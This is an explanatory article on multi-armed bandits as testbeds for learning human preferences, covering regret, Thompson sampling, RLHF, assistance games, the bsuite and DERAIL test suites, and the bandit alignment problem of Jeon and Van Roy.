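# Bandit Testbeds for Learning from Human Preferences

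## What is a bandit problem, and how can it represent learning from human preferences?

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error. In each round, an agent picks one of a fixed set of options and sees what it yields, but not what the others would have yielded. Its choice does not change which options are available in later rounds or how they behave. The name comes from slot machines, once known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payout rates can find the best one only by playing them.

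Bandit problems were first applied to medicine in 1933, when William Thompson proposed a rule for dividing patients between two treatments while evidence about the treatments was still coming in. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces the much later spread of his rule to advertising, recommendation and website testing. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, have since adapted the bandit problem by hiding the reward from the agent. The agent then has to learn from people which outcomes are good while it is already acting.

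### Arms, reward and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the standard version of the bandit problem. An agent chooses one of $K$ options, called arms, in each of $T$ rounds, where $T$ is called the horizon. Pulling arm $a$ yields a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed distribution, which has mean $\mu(a)$. The agent knows $K$ and $T$ but none of the means. For a news site, each candidate headline is an arm and a click is a reward of 1. If the site sees something about the reader before it chooses, such as a location, the problem becomes a contextual bandit, and the site has to learn a rule that matches headlines to readers. In reinforcement learning more generally, an action also changes the state the agent faces next, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the bandit as the special case without such transitions.

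A total of 600 clicks is hard to judge by itself, because some sets of headlines are better than others. The usual score is therefore regret, the reward lost by not having pulled the best arm from the start:

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the mean of the best arm and $a_t$ is the agent's choice in round $t$. The formula uses mean rewards, so pulling the best arm adds no regret, even if the reward happens to be low. Each inferior arm adds its number of pulls times its gap, which is the difference between its mean and the best arm's mean. With three arms of mean 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a hundred pulls of the last add 20 to regret. Classical statistics would judge the agent by how well it fits the data, whereas reinforcement learning typically uses regret (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*). An agent can have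 low regret and still estimate the bad arms' means poorly, because it had no reason to study them.

An agent that settles permanently on the 0.7 arm loses 0.2 per round, so its regret grows linearly with the horizon. Sublinear regret means that the average loss per round shrinks to zero. A worst-case bound on regret holds even for the hardest set of means. A Bayesian bound holds on average over a prior, which is a probability distribution over the sets of means the agent might meet, so its usefulness depends on how accurate the prior is.

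The problem is hard because the agent's choices determine which rewards it sees. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes collecting informative data and earning reward as competing goals. Russo and colleagues show how an agent can fail by being greedy, always pulling the arm with the highest current estimate. Suppose the agent initially expects 0.5 from each of the three arms above, tries the 0.7 arm first and gets two rewards in a row. Its estimate for that arm rises and eventually settles near 0.7, while its estimates for the two better arms stay at 0.5 because it never pulls them. Across ten thousand simulated runs of a thousand rounds, the greedy agent's average loss per round did not fall to zero. An agent that only explores, pulling the three arms in rotation forever, also has linear regret, losing 0.1 per round on average.

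The simplest compromise is explore-then-exploit, which pulls every arm $N$ times and then stays with the one that did best. A larger $N$ uses more rounds for exploration but improves the estimates only slowly, since their error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Slivkins chooses $N$ to balance exploration against estimation error and gets regret of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. Algorithms that adjust their exploration to the rewards they have already seen reduce this to order $\sqrt{KT}$, again up to a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can improve on order $\sqrt{KT}$ for the hardest instance. With a handful of arms and a million rounds, this reduces regret from roughly 10,000 to roughly 1,000.

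### Two ways to balance exploring and exploiting

To adjust its exploration, an agent needs to track how uncertain it is about each arm. The easiest case is a Bernoulli arm, which pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The agent can express its belief about that probability as a beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(s, f)$, adding 1 to $s$ after each success and 1 to $f$ after each failure. The mean is $s/(s+f)$. An agent that knows nothing about the arm starts from $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, the uniform distribution over probabilities from 0 to 1. After three successes in four pulls, its belief is $\text{Beta}(4,2)$. The mean is 2/3, lower than the raw success rate of 3/4, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 1/2. At this point its belief is still wide, with a standard deviation of 0.18. After 300 successes in 400 pulls, the mean would be 0.75 and the standard deviation only 0.02.

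Thompson sampling uses these beliefs directly to choose an arm. In each round, the agent draws one random value from its current distribution for each arm, pulls the arm with the highest value, and updates that arm's distribution based on the result. It therefore chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one, given the evidence so far. In an example from Russo and colleagues, the agent has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm only five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It almost never picks the second arm because a thousand pulls are strong evidence that this arm is worse than the first. The third arm has the same 40% success rate as the second, but five pulls are too few to rule out that it is the best.

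Upper confidence bound algorithms explore without any random draws. For each arm the agent computes an optimistic estimate and pulls the arm for which it is highest. In UCB1, the version that Slivkins analyses, the estimate is

$$\bar\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n(a)}}$$

where $\bar\mu(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n(a)$ the number of times the agent has pulled it. An arm can come out on top because it has paid well or because the agent has hardly tried it, and either is a reason to pull it. With the same three arms and a horizon of 10,000, the estimates are about 0.74, 0.54 and 2.3, so the agent turns to the barely tried arm. If that arm goes on paying 0.4 on average, it loses its lead after roughly 160 pulls. The margin is very wide (no mean reward can exceed 1), because the guarantee has to hold whatever the means turn out to be.

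### RLHF and the Bradley-Terry model

The best-known practical case of learning from human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) places RLHF in post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, usually a neural network, to give responses scores that predict these choices. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well. This last step usually includes KL regularisation, a penalty for moving the model's probabilities away from those of a fixed reference policy, typically the same language model before the step began.

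Fitting scores to choices requires an assumption about how the two are related. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model. If responses $i$ and $j$ have rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, a person prefers $i$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

When $r_i$ exceeds $r_j$ by $\ln 4$, about 1.39, the exponential equals 1/4 and the probability is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a comparison cannot show whether both responses were good or both were bad.

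Many models multiply the difference by a rationality parameter $\beta$, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With the gap of $\ln 4$, the person picks it 94% of the time at $\beta = 2$, 67% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 50% at $\beta = 0$. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) use this form in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. It is the Bradley-Terry model when $\beta = 1$. They acknowledge that it misses some nuances of human decisions, but they value it because the modelled person, like real people, makes more mistakes when the two options are close in value.

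Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* frame preference learning as a bandit problem in which the prompt is the context, the candidate responses are the arms, and the feedback is a Bradley-Terry comparison. Each whole response counts as a single pull of an arm.

### Hiding the reward

In an ordinary bandit, the reward counts towards the agent's score and also gives the agent evidence about the arm. In models of preference learning, the reward still counts, but the agent never observes it and instead learns about value from people. A chatbot is in a similar position after answering a question, because the conversation may end without any sign of whether the answer was useful to the reader. Bandit theory already includes such cases in a class of problems called partial monitoring, which Slivkins describes. In these problems, each pull produces a reward and a separate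 piece of feedback, which can be any message.

An agent can get the missing information by asking for it, as in Freedman and colleagues' hidden utility bandit, where the agent can query an expert instead of pulling an arm. Each arm yields items, and the agent sees each item but not its utility. In their example, the agent pulls one arm and gets an apple, worth 8, then pulls the other and gets a banana, worth 2, but it can't tell that the apple was better. On the third step it asks the expert, who prefers apples, and from then on it pulls the first arm. The agent also doesn't know at first what each arm tends to yield, so it must learn about the world as well as about preferences.

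Freedman and colleagues score the agent by its discounted total utility, in which later utility counts for less. When the agent queries a teacher, it incurs the teacher's fee for that step instead of receiving an item. Suppose the first arm always yields apples, the second always yields bananas, and a reliable expert charges no fee. The agent's regret is 6 for the banana and 8 for the round spent asking, a total of 14 however long the horizon. An agent that never asks has no grounds for favouring either fruit, so it loses an average of 3 per round for as long as it runs.

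An agent can also learn preferences by watching what people choose. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a bandit version called the "bandit apprentice" game. Several people first pull arms, revealing which ones they like, and a robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Nothing is deducted from the robot's reward for observing these choices, but people who know it is watching may pull an arm to influence what it does later.

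The remaining channel is comparison. In a dueling bandit, for example, the agent picks two arms in each round and learns only which one won. The Stanford slides justify this on the grounds that people can often compare two things more easily and reliably than they can give either an absolute score. In practice the channels overlap. The experts in the hidden utility bandit answer the agent's queries with comparisons, and the comparisons in RLHF come from annotators whose time costs money.

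### Assistance games

Several of these bandits are simplified versions of a more general model, the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot in a world whose state depends on both players' actions. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameters of the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over those parameters and learns about them from the human's actions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits the idea to Fern and colleagues, who published a version in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs".

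The human has a reason to teach the robot because the two share a payoff. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of staples and paperclips. A robot watches her and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.52 to her and a paperclip 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples by some unknown margin and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that takes the mix as a sign that she values the two almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

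Solving such games is difficult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, in which the robot's past observations matter only through its current beliefs about the reward. This greatly simplifies the problem, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes the planning as intractable at run time. According to *AssistanceZero*, several earlier studies used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, in small grid worlds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient algorithms for a repeated version, but measures their regret against only $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the reward that the best joint strategy would have obtained. The same paper proves that no efficient algorithm can keep regret sublinear against a higher fraction, unless a conjecture that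 most complexity theorists accept is false.

A bandit avoids much of this difficulty by leaving out parts of the interaction. In the bandit apprentice game, the people finish acting before the robot starts. In Freedman and colleagues' setup, teachers act only when the agent asks and answer by a formula fixed in advance, which leaves a single agent planning under uncertainty. Such a teacher cannot accept a small loss to be better understood, as the person with the staples did.

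## What makes a small bandit useful as a shared testbed?

A testbed is a fully specified problem on which researchers can compare their methods, and it is most useful when theorists and experimenters can both work on it. The standard bandit with Bernoulli arms has played this role for decades. Modelling a person as a teacher who answers by a fixed formula is unrealistic, but it keeps the problem small enough to analyse on paper and to simulate thousands of times.

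One reason is that the beta distribution the agent keeps for each arm is exactly the correct belief given the prior and the data. If the agent does badly, the cause must be its prior or how it chooses arms. An agent built on a neural network can only approximate its uncertainty, so a bad approximation can be mistaken for a bad exploration rule.

Researchers also know how good a score can get. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, over a long horizon, regret must grow at least as fast as

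$$\left[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a)<\mu^*} \frac{\mu^*-\mu(a)}{D(\mu(a)\,\|\,\mu^*)}\right]\ln T$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two payout rates apart. (The result covers algorithms that do well on every instance. An agent that always pulls the first arm has no regret if that arm happens to be the best.) With one arm of mean 0.5 and nine of mean 0.4, the sum is about 45, so a horizon ten times longer adds at least 103 or so to regret. An experimenter who measures an increase of 110 knows that there is little left to gain.

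When the prior is known and later rewards count for less, a method called Gittins indices gives the exact optimal strategy. Small changes to the problem can make this method intractable. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) propose a bandit with a hidden reward as a testbed for alignment, and note that Gittins indices are intractable for it.

A bandit also isolates the difficulty of learning about the arms. The agent's choices don't affect later rounds, so it can't lose reward by planning badly or forgetting its state. Researchers can therefore change a single feature, such as whether the agent sees the reward, and attribute the change in regret to that feature.

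### How Thompson sampling won acceptance

Thompson sampling benefited from all these properties, but only nearly eighty years after it was proposed. Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, called it "surprisingly unpopular" and suspected that the lack of theory was the reason. Earlier proofs had shown that the method's loss per round eventually shrinks to zero, but not how fast.

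Chapelle and Li simulated one arm that paid off with probability 0.5 and either 9 or 99 others that paid off with probability 0.4 or 0.48. They averaged 100 runs per setting, each at least a million rounds long. Thompson sampling had lower regret than an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, even though UCB used the best of the confidence bounds they tried. Thompson sampling's regret also rose with the logarithm of the horizon, at close to the slope of the Lai-Robbins bound. This showed that Thompson sampling was close to optimal, which a comparison with UCB alone could not have shown.

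Thompson sampling's advantage over UCB grew when feedback arrived late, as it does on real websites. In a simulation with ten items, where new items occasionally replaced old ones, regret after a million rounds was 24,145 for UCB and 9,105 for Thompson sampling. When results arrived only every 1,000 rounds, regret rose to 226,220 and 59,256. UCB is deterministic, so it repeats a bad choice until new results arrive, while Thompson sampling spreads its choices by drawing at random.

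Because simulated rounds take almost no compute, Chapelle and Li could also run enough of them to catch a rare failure. When they artificially narrowed the agent's beliefs, it explored less and often had lower regret. But in some of the thousand repetitions, its regret became very large.

They then tried the method on advertising, with real ads and web pages but simulated clicks. The agent's beliefs were only approximate here, so they checked them and found that its 95% intervals contained the true click rate 95.1% of the time. Regret in the click rate was 3.81% for standard Thompson sampling, 4.14% for the best setting of a UCB algorithm that uses context, and 31.95% for random choice. On records of 34 million visits to Yahoo's front page, Thompson sampling again held up better than UCB when updates came an hour late.

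Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, cited these results and several other empirical studies as a reason to look for a proof. They gave the first proof that Thompson sampling's regret grows only logarithmically. This was difficult mainly because the best arm can perform poorly in its first few pulls. UCB's bonus for rarely tried arms ensures that the agent returns to that arm, but a Thompson sampling agent returns only when its random draw for the arm is high.

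Suppose the best arm has mean 0.5, and the agent already knows that the only other arm has mean 0.4. If the best arm fails on its first three pulls, the belief about it is $\text{Beta}(1,4)$, and a draw from that belief exceeds 0.4 with probability $0.6^4$, or 13%. The agent will then pull the worse arm about seven times on average before it tries the best one again. After ten failures in a row, the average wait is about 275 rounds. But ten straight failures happen with probability 1 in 1,024, and each further failure halves that probability while multiplying the wait by only about 1.67, so the expected wait from such starts is finite. Agrawal and Goyal's proof bounds these waits for every possible record of successes and failures, which is feasible because the beliefs are exact beta distributions.

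For more than two arms, their bound grew at the right rate but was too large to be useful. In the ten-arm setting with means of 0.5 and 0.4, it is of order $810{,}000 \ln T$, or about 11 million after a million rounds. An agent that pulled a bad arm every time would have a regret of only 100,000. In Chapelle and Li's simulation, the regret stayed below 900.

Proofs soon followed the simulations. In May 2012, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved in *Thompson Sampling* (2012) that the method matches the Lai-Robbins rate for Bernoulli rewards, settling a question they described as open since 1933. In June, Li and Chapelle asked theorists for further regret bounds in *Open Problem* (2012). In September, Agrawal and Goyal answered in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) with a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, close to the best any algorithm can achieve. The simulations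 had given theorists a specific result to prove by showing a slope that matched a known bound, although they had proved nothing about long horizons in general.

### Two suites of small tests: bsuite and DERAIL

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach beyond bandits with bsuite, a collection of small tests for reinforcement learning agents. Each test should target one issue, leave out anything that might confuse the result, push agents beyond their normal range, come in many sizes and run in under 30 minutes on a standard processor. At 2019 prices, a full evaluation of one common agent cost less than $6. The suite includes a simple bandit, but only to check basic competence.

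One of its tests isolates memory. The agent sees a single bit, waits a set number of steps and earns a reward for repeating the bit. Two agents without a working memory learned nothing once the wait exceeded one step. A third, with a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, did well up to 30 steps but no better than chance beyond that. This limit matched the length of the sequences Osband and colleagues had trained it on.

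Another test, "deep sea", isolates exploration. The agent moves down a square grid one row at a time and receives a small penalty for each step to the right. If it goes right every time, it earns a reward of 1, which far outweighs the penalties. On a grid with 20 rows, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Of three agents, only Bootstrapped DQN learned efficiently on large grids. It keeps several estimates of each action's value, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain it is. It failed on the larger grids with one or three estimates, but 10 were enough and 30 added little. Proven bounds had not predicted this pattern, so the test also pointed to a gap in the theory.

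Other papers have used both the suite and the idea behind it. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) uses bsuite to compare three agents with the same network architecture, and *Towards Creating a Standardized Collection of Simple and Targeted Experiments* (2021) proposes similar tests for recommender systems.

Agents in bsuite observe their reward. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a comparable suite for agents that have to learn from human data, either by inferring a reward or by imitating demonstrations. The experimenters know the true reward and use it to generate the data, so they can measure how far the learned behaviour falls short. Like Osband and colleagues, Freire and colleagues ask for isolation and simplicity. They also ask for coverage, meaning that an agent that passes every test should be likely to do well on general tasks.

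In the DERAIL task "RiskyPath", a safe route reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps. A shortcut reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise leads to a loss of 100, so it is worth −49.5 on average. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used way of inferring rewards from demonstrations, did badly on this task because it treats the demonstrator as choosing whole paths, including whether the shortcut succeeds. A later version that accounts for chance did well.

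Testing on a pair of tasks exposed biases that would have looked like skill on either task alone. Both tasks let the agent end an episode early, but each step earns 1 in one task and costs 1 in the other. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of the same imitation method. Two matched the expert when staying was right but did worse than random when leaving was right, and the third had the opposite bias.

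The result closest to a bandit comes from a task called "Branching", in which the agent has to make ten correct binary choices in a row before it receives any reward, so random choices succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average. An early form of RLHF, which learns a reward from comparisons while training an agent on it, did worse here than methods that could copy an expert. Freire and colleagues suggest that this happens because the agent produces the behaviour it submits for comparison and is trained to avoid whatever currently has a low predicted reward. If it reaches a good new state by chance, the prediction there is arbitrary and probably low. The agent then avoids that state, so no comparison ever corrects the prediction, and a greedy bandit agent gets stuck in the same way.

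Freire and colleagues tried three remedies. The most reliable was taking a random action 10% of the time while collecting behaviour to compare, which left returns about the same or higher on every task. An exploration bonus helped on Branching but did badly on two tasks with large state spaces, probably because the agent explored too much. These comparisons favour exploration because DERAIL scores only the agent's final policy. If it scored regret instead, taking random actions at a fixed rate would make regret grow linearly.

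The failures may also depend on settings, because Freire and colleagues used mostly default values and did no tuning. The true reward determined every comparison, so the suite can't be used to test how a method handles human error or whether a comparison is worth the effort of collecting it.

### Refuting, comparing and predicting

How much evidence researchers need from a small model depends on what they want to conclude, and a counterexample requires the least. RiskyPath, which has four states, refutes the claim that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning leads to good behaviour in every environment. It doesn't have to resemble a real task, because the claim covers every task. But this one failure doesn't show how often the method fails elsewhere.

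A comparison of growth rates requires more, because it has to hold as the horizon lengthens and across a family of instances. Simulations stop at some horizon, and the curves may cross later. The version of Thompson sampling with artificially narrow beliefs tended to have lower average regret at moderate horizons but did worse in the long run. Proofs cover every horizon, but an upper bound can be thousands of times larger than the actual loss, as Agrawal and Goyal's first one was. If two algorithms have only upper bounds, the one with the smaller bound may still be worse. A lower bound on one algorithm's regret and an upper bound on the other's can settle the comparison, and simulations can then show whether the difference appears at horizons that matter in practice.

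Predicting how a large system will behave is harder still, because it requires evidence from outside the bandit that the features it lacks would not change the result. Jeon and Van Roy make this kind of prediction when they argue that linear regret in their model raises serious concerns about using explore-then-exploit methods to align superintelligent systems.

A well-understood bandit result, such as the failure of greedy agents, can weaken in a richer setting. In Chapelle and Li's advertising test, a greedy agent that always showed the ad with the highest estimated click rate had a regret of 5.00%, almost the same as the 4.98% of the best rule that mixed in random choices. They tentatively suggest that the users and pages kept changing, which made even the greedy agent try different ads.

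## Can an agent learn about the world and about a person's preferences at once?

An advertising system observes whether a reader clicks, so it only has to learn how often each ad succeeds. An agent acting for a person may have to learn both what its actions lead to and how much the person values the results. It can learn both at once, but several standard ways of exploring fail because they either never stop asking questions or never ask any. Jeon and Van Roy designed the bandit alignment problem to study this difficulty and offered it in October 2024 as a testbed for theory and experiment.

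Jeon and Van Roy describe developers as training language models on human preferences in two phases. Developers first collect people's judgements without explicitly considering the cost, then deploy a model that no longer explores. Jeon and Van Roy consider it almost certain that the first phase will miss some fatal cases, and they argue that repeating the two phases at intervals is a poor remedy. They propose instead to subtract from the agent's reward for each question and add to it for good outcomes. An agent that maximises its long-run reward then has a reason to ask whenever the answer would add more reward than the question takes away.

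### Why not an assistance game?

The assistance game also gives a robot a reason to learn what a person wants, but Jeon and Van Roy object that it treats the world as known. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition of the game includes the probability of each next state given both players' actions, so the robot is uncertain only about the reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a more recent version, still follows the convention that both players know the prior over the person's goals. Jeon and Van Roy argue that neither people nor machines will ever know their environment completely, so the agent must explore it while learning about the person.

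This objection is accurate about the definition, but Jeon and Van Roy were not the first to drop the assumption. They build on the hidden utility bandit, in which the agent also has to learn what each arm yields.

Their other objection concerns computation. An assistance game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. Jeon and Van Roy argue that this framing often confines people to algorithms that solve POMDPs, exactly or approximately. They point out that even an ordinary bandit is formally a POMDP, but that practitioners rarely use POMDP solvers on bandits because the solvers scale badly. Simpler rules such as Thompson sampling do well on bandits, and approximate versions of them work with neural networks.

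*AssistanceZero*, published in 2025, weakens this second objection. Its assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. An assistant trained with a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped. The successful system learned to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then used those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. With a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a system that had learned by imitating the expert. So researchers were able to find a method that scales within the POMDP framing. But the assistant in this game is uncertain about the plan and the person, and does not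 have to learn how blocks behave.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves a regret guarantee of order $T^{3/4}$ for a repeated game, with regret measured against a fraction of the best joint reward. In that game, too, the person sees the state of the world and the assistant must infer it from her actions.

Jeon and Van Roy drop the assistance game, and with it the person's incentive to teach the agent. Her answers in the bandit alignment problem follow fixed probabilities, as they do in the hidden utility bandit.

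### Arms with matching questions

A bandit alignment problem has two sets of actions. Environment actions, $\mathcal{A}_e$, lead to outcomes whose probabilities depend on an unknown parameter $\phi$. Query actions, $\mathcal{A}_h$, lead to the person's answers, whose probabilities depend on another unknown parameter, $\theta$. The reward is a function of the action, the observation and $\theta$. The agent begins with a prior over both parameters. It sees every outcome and answer but never a reward. The definition doesn't require the person to know $\phi$.

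Jeon and Van Roy's theorems and experiment concern one simple instance, the beta-Bernoulli bandit alignment problem. It has $N$ arms and one question about each. Pulling arm $a$ gives outcome 1 with probability $\phi_a$ and 0 otherwise. Asking the question about arm $a$ gives answer 1 with probability $\theta_a$ and 0 otherwise. The $2N$ probabilities have independent uniform priors, so the agent can keep an exact beta posterior for each, as in the ordinary Bernoulli bandit.

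Asking any question earns −1. Pulling arm $a$ earns $\theta_a$ if the outcome is 1 and $1-\theta_a$ if it is 0. The mean reward of the arm is therefore

$$\phi_a\theta_a + (1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(\phi_a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(\theta_a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The right-hand side rearranges the formula in the paper to show that an arm is good when its usual outcome is the one the person prefers. If an arm gives outcome 1 with probability 0.9, its mean reward is 0.74 when $\theta_a$ is 0.8 and 0.26 when $\theta_a$ is 0.2. An arm whose outcome is a fair coin flip has a mean reward of 1/2, whatever the person prefers.

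The rearranged formula also shows why the agent needs both kinds of evidence. Suppose it has pulled an arm a thousand times but never asked about it. Its expectation for $\theta_a$ is still 1/2, so the second bracket is zero on average and the arm's expected reward stays at 1/2. The expected reward would also stay at 1/2 after a thousand questions without a pull. After one pull and one question about the same arm, both with the result 1, it rises to 0.56.

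Each question increases regret by the fee of 1 plus the mean reward the best arm would have earned on that step. If that mean is 0.8, each question adds 1.8 to regret.

Jeon and Van Roy do not claim that this reward function is reasonable outside this problem. Another simplification is that preferences are independent across arms, so an answer about one arm gives no information about any other. A person with general tastes would be easier to learn about, because each answer would give information about many arms.

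### Asking forever, or stopping too soon

Because each question carries a fee, an agent can ask too many. Jeon and Van Roy show in their first lemma that an agent with at least probability $\delta$ of asking a question in every stretch of $\tau$ steps has regret of at least $\delta T/\tau$, which is linear in the horizon $T$. An agent that asks one question every thousand steps forever therefore has linear regret, however useful its early questions were.

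Linear regret can still be small at realistic horizons. With 16 arms, the best arm's mean is about 0.80 on average (calculated from the uniform priors, not taken from the paper). Asking a question every thousand steps would then add about 1,800 to the regret over a million steps. An agent that never asks accumulates about 300,000, also linearly. The lemma groups the two agents together because it describes regret as the horizon grows without limit.

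The second lemma concerns agents that choose every action with at least some fixed probability at every step. Their regret is linear, as it would be in an ordinary bandit, but it is larger here because half of the actions are questions. Suppose an agent already knows the best of 16 arms and pulls it 90% of the time, but otherwise picks at random from all 32 actions. By the same kind of calculation, it loses about 0.105 per step, of which 0.09 comes from the questions.

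An agent can avoid these endless losses by exploring for $\tau$ steps and then stopping. In Jeon and Van Roy's version of explore-then-exploit, the agent first takes whichever action yields the most information. Each new observation of a rate yields less information than the last, so this rule amounts to trying all arms and questions equally often. After $\tau$ steps, the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected reward. It still sees the outcomes of its pulls, but it never asks another question, because asking has a reward of −1.

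Their Theorem 3 states that such an agent's regret is at least of order $|\mathcal{A}| + T$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the total number of arms and questions. They argue intuitively that, however large $\tau$ is, there is some chance that the agent has misjudged which arm is best when it stops asking, in which case the loss continues for the rest of the horizon.

Two good arms show how large that chance can be. Suppose one has $\phi = \theta = 0.9$, for a mean of 0.82, and the other has $\phi = 0.9$ and $\theta = 0.875$, for a mean of 0.80. Using a normal approximation that is not in the paper, an agent would rank the arms wrongly about 34% of the time after 100 observations of each of the four rates, and about 18% of the time after 500 of each. A mistake loses only 0.02 per step on average, but the agent cannot learn more about what the person prefers.

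The theorem depends on $\tau$ staying fixed as the horizon grows. It does not cover an exploration phase that lengthens with the horizon, because that can make the chance of a mistake shrink. The term in $|\mathcal{A}|$ also has limited significance, since the loss over a phase of $\tau$ steps can't exceed $2\tau$, however many actions there are.

### Thompson sampling never asks

Thompson sampling does well in the ordinary Bernoulli bandit, but it never asks a question in the bandit alignment problem. It only takes actions that could be the best, and asking a question never is, because its reward is −1 while the reward for every pull is at least 0. Upper confidence bound algorithms fail for the same reason.

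Jeon and Van Roy's Theorem 5 states that Thompson sampling therefore has linear regret. They don't give the size of the loss, but it can be calculated from the priors. Without answers, every arm's expected reward stays at 1/2, so the agent does no better than if it always pulled the first arm. On each step it loses the difference between the best arm's mean and 1/2. Averaged over the prior, this difference is 5/54, or about 0.093, with 2 arms and about 0.30 with 16. The loss is greater with more arms because the best of 16 is usually better than the best of 2.

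The paper's argument uses Lemma 4, which wrongly states that Thompson sampling pulls every arm with equal probability at every step. Suppose there are three arms, and the agent has learned that $\phi$ is 1/2 for the first and 1 for the other two. The first arm's mean is then 1/2. The means of the others equal their values of $\theta$, which can still be anything from 0 to 1. The first arm is best only if both values are below 1/2, which has probability 1/4. The other two arms share the remaining probability equally, so Thompson sampling pulls the three arms with probabilities 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. It pulls arms with predictable outcomes more often because they could turn out to be very good.

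The lemma is true for two arms by symmetry. Theorem 5 holds for any number of arms, because it doesn't matter how the agent divides its pulls when each pull is worth 1/2 in expectation.

Thompson sampling's difficulty with such problems was already known. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) describes a problem with $K$ ordinary arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. An additional arm gives $1/(2k)$ when arm $k$ is the good one. This reward is at most 1/2, so the additional arm is never the best choice, but pulling it once identifies the good arm. Thompson sampling never pulls it and instead tries the ordinary arms one at a time. With $K = 100$, Thompson sampling loses about 50 in total reward on average, compared with always pulling the good arm. Pulling the additional arm once and the good arm from then on loses just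 under 1.

A question in the bandit alignment problem is a noisier kind of revealing action that concerns only one arm. Thompson sampling fails there because the problem gives questions a lower reward than any pull and offers no other source of information about preferences. The failure does not extend to every problem in which an agent has to learn preferences, since Thompson sampling could learn from ordinary actions if they also revealed something about what the person wanted.

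*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar limit for a coding assistant that can run tests but can't observe everything that makes a program good. Its bound on Thompson sampling's regret has one term of order $\sqrt{T}$ for what the tests can reveal and another for the hidden component of the reward. More testing doesn't remove the second term, so the expected reward levels off below the best achievable. Unlike the agent in Jeon and Van Roy's problem, which could ask a person at any step, this assistant has nobody to ask.

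### Putting a price on information

Information-directed sampling (IDS), which Russo and Van Roy introduced, can choose an action that is certain to be inferior if it teaches the agent enough. At each step it looks for the mix of actions $\pi$ with the lowest information ratio. In Jeon and Van Roy's version this is

$$\Gamma_t(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R^* - R_{t+1} \mid H_t\right]^2}{\mathbb{I}(\theta,\phi;\,A_t,O_{t+1} \mid H_t)}$$

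where $H_t$ is everything the agent has seen so far and $R^*$ is the mean reward of the best action. The numerator is the square of the regret that the agent expects from the next step. The denominator is the mutual information between the next observation and the unknown rates, which measures how much the agent expects to learn. A costly action can therefore be worthwhile, but only if it is informative.

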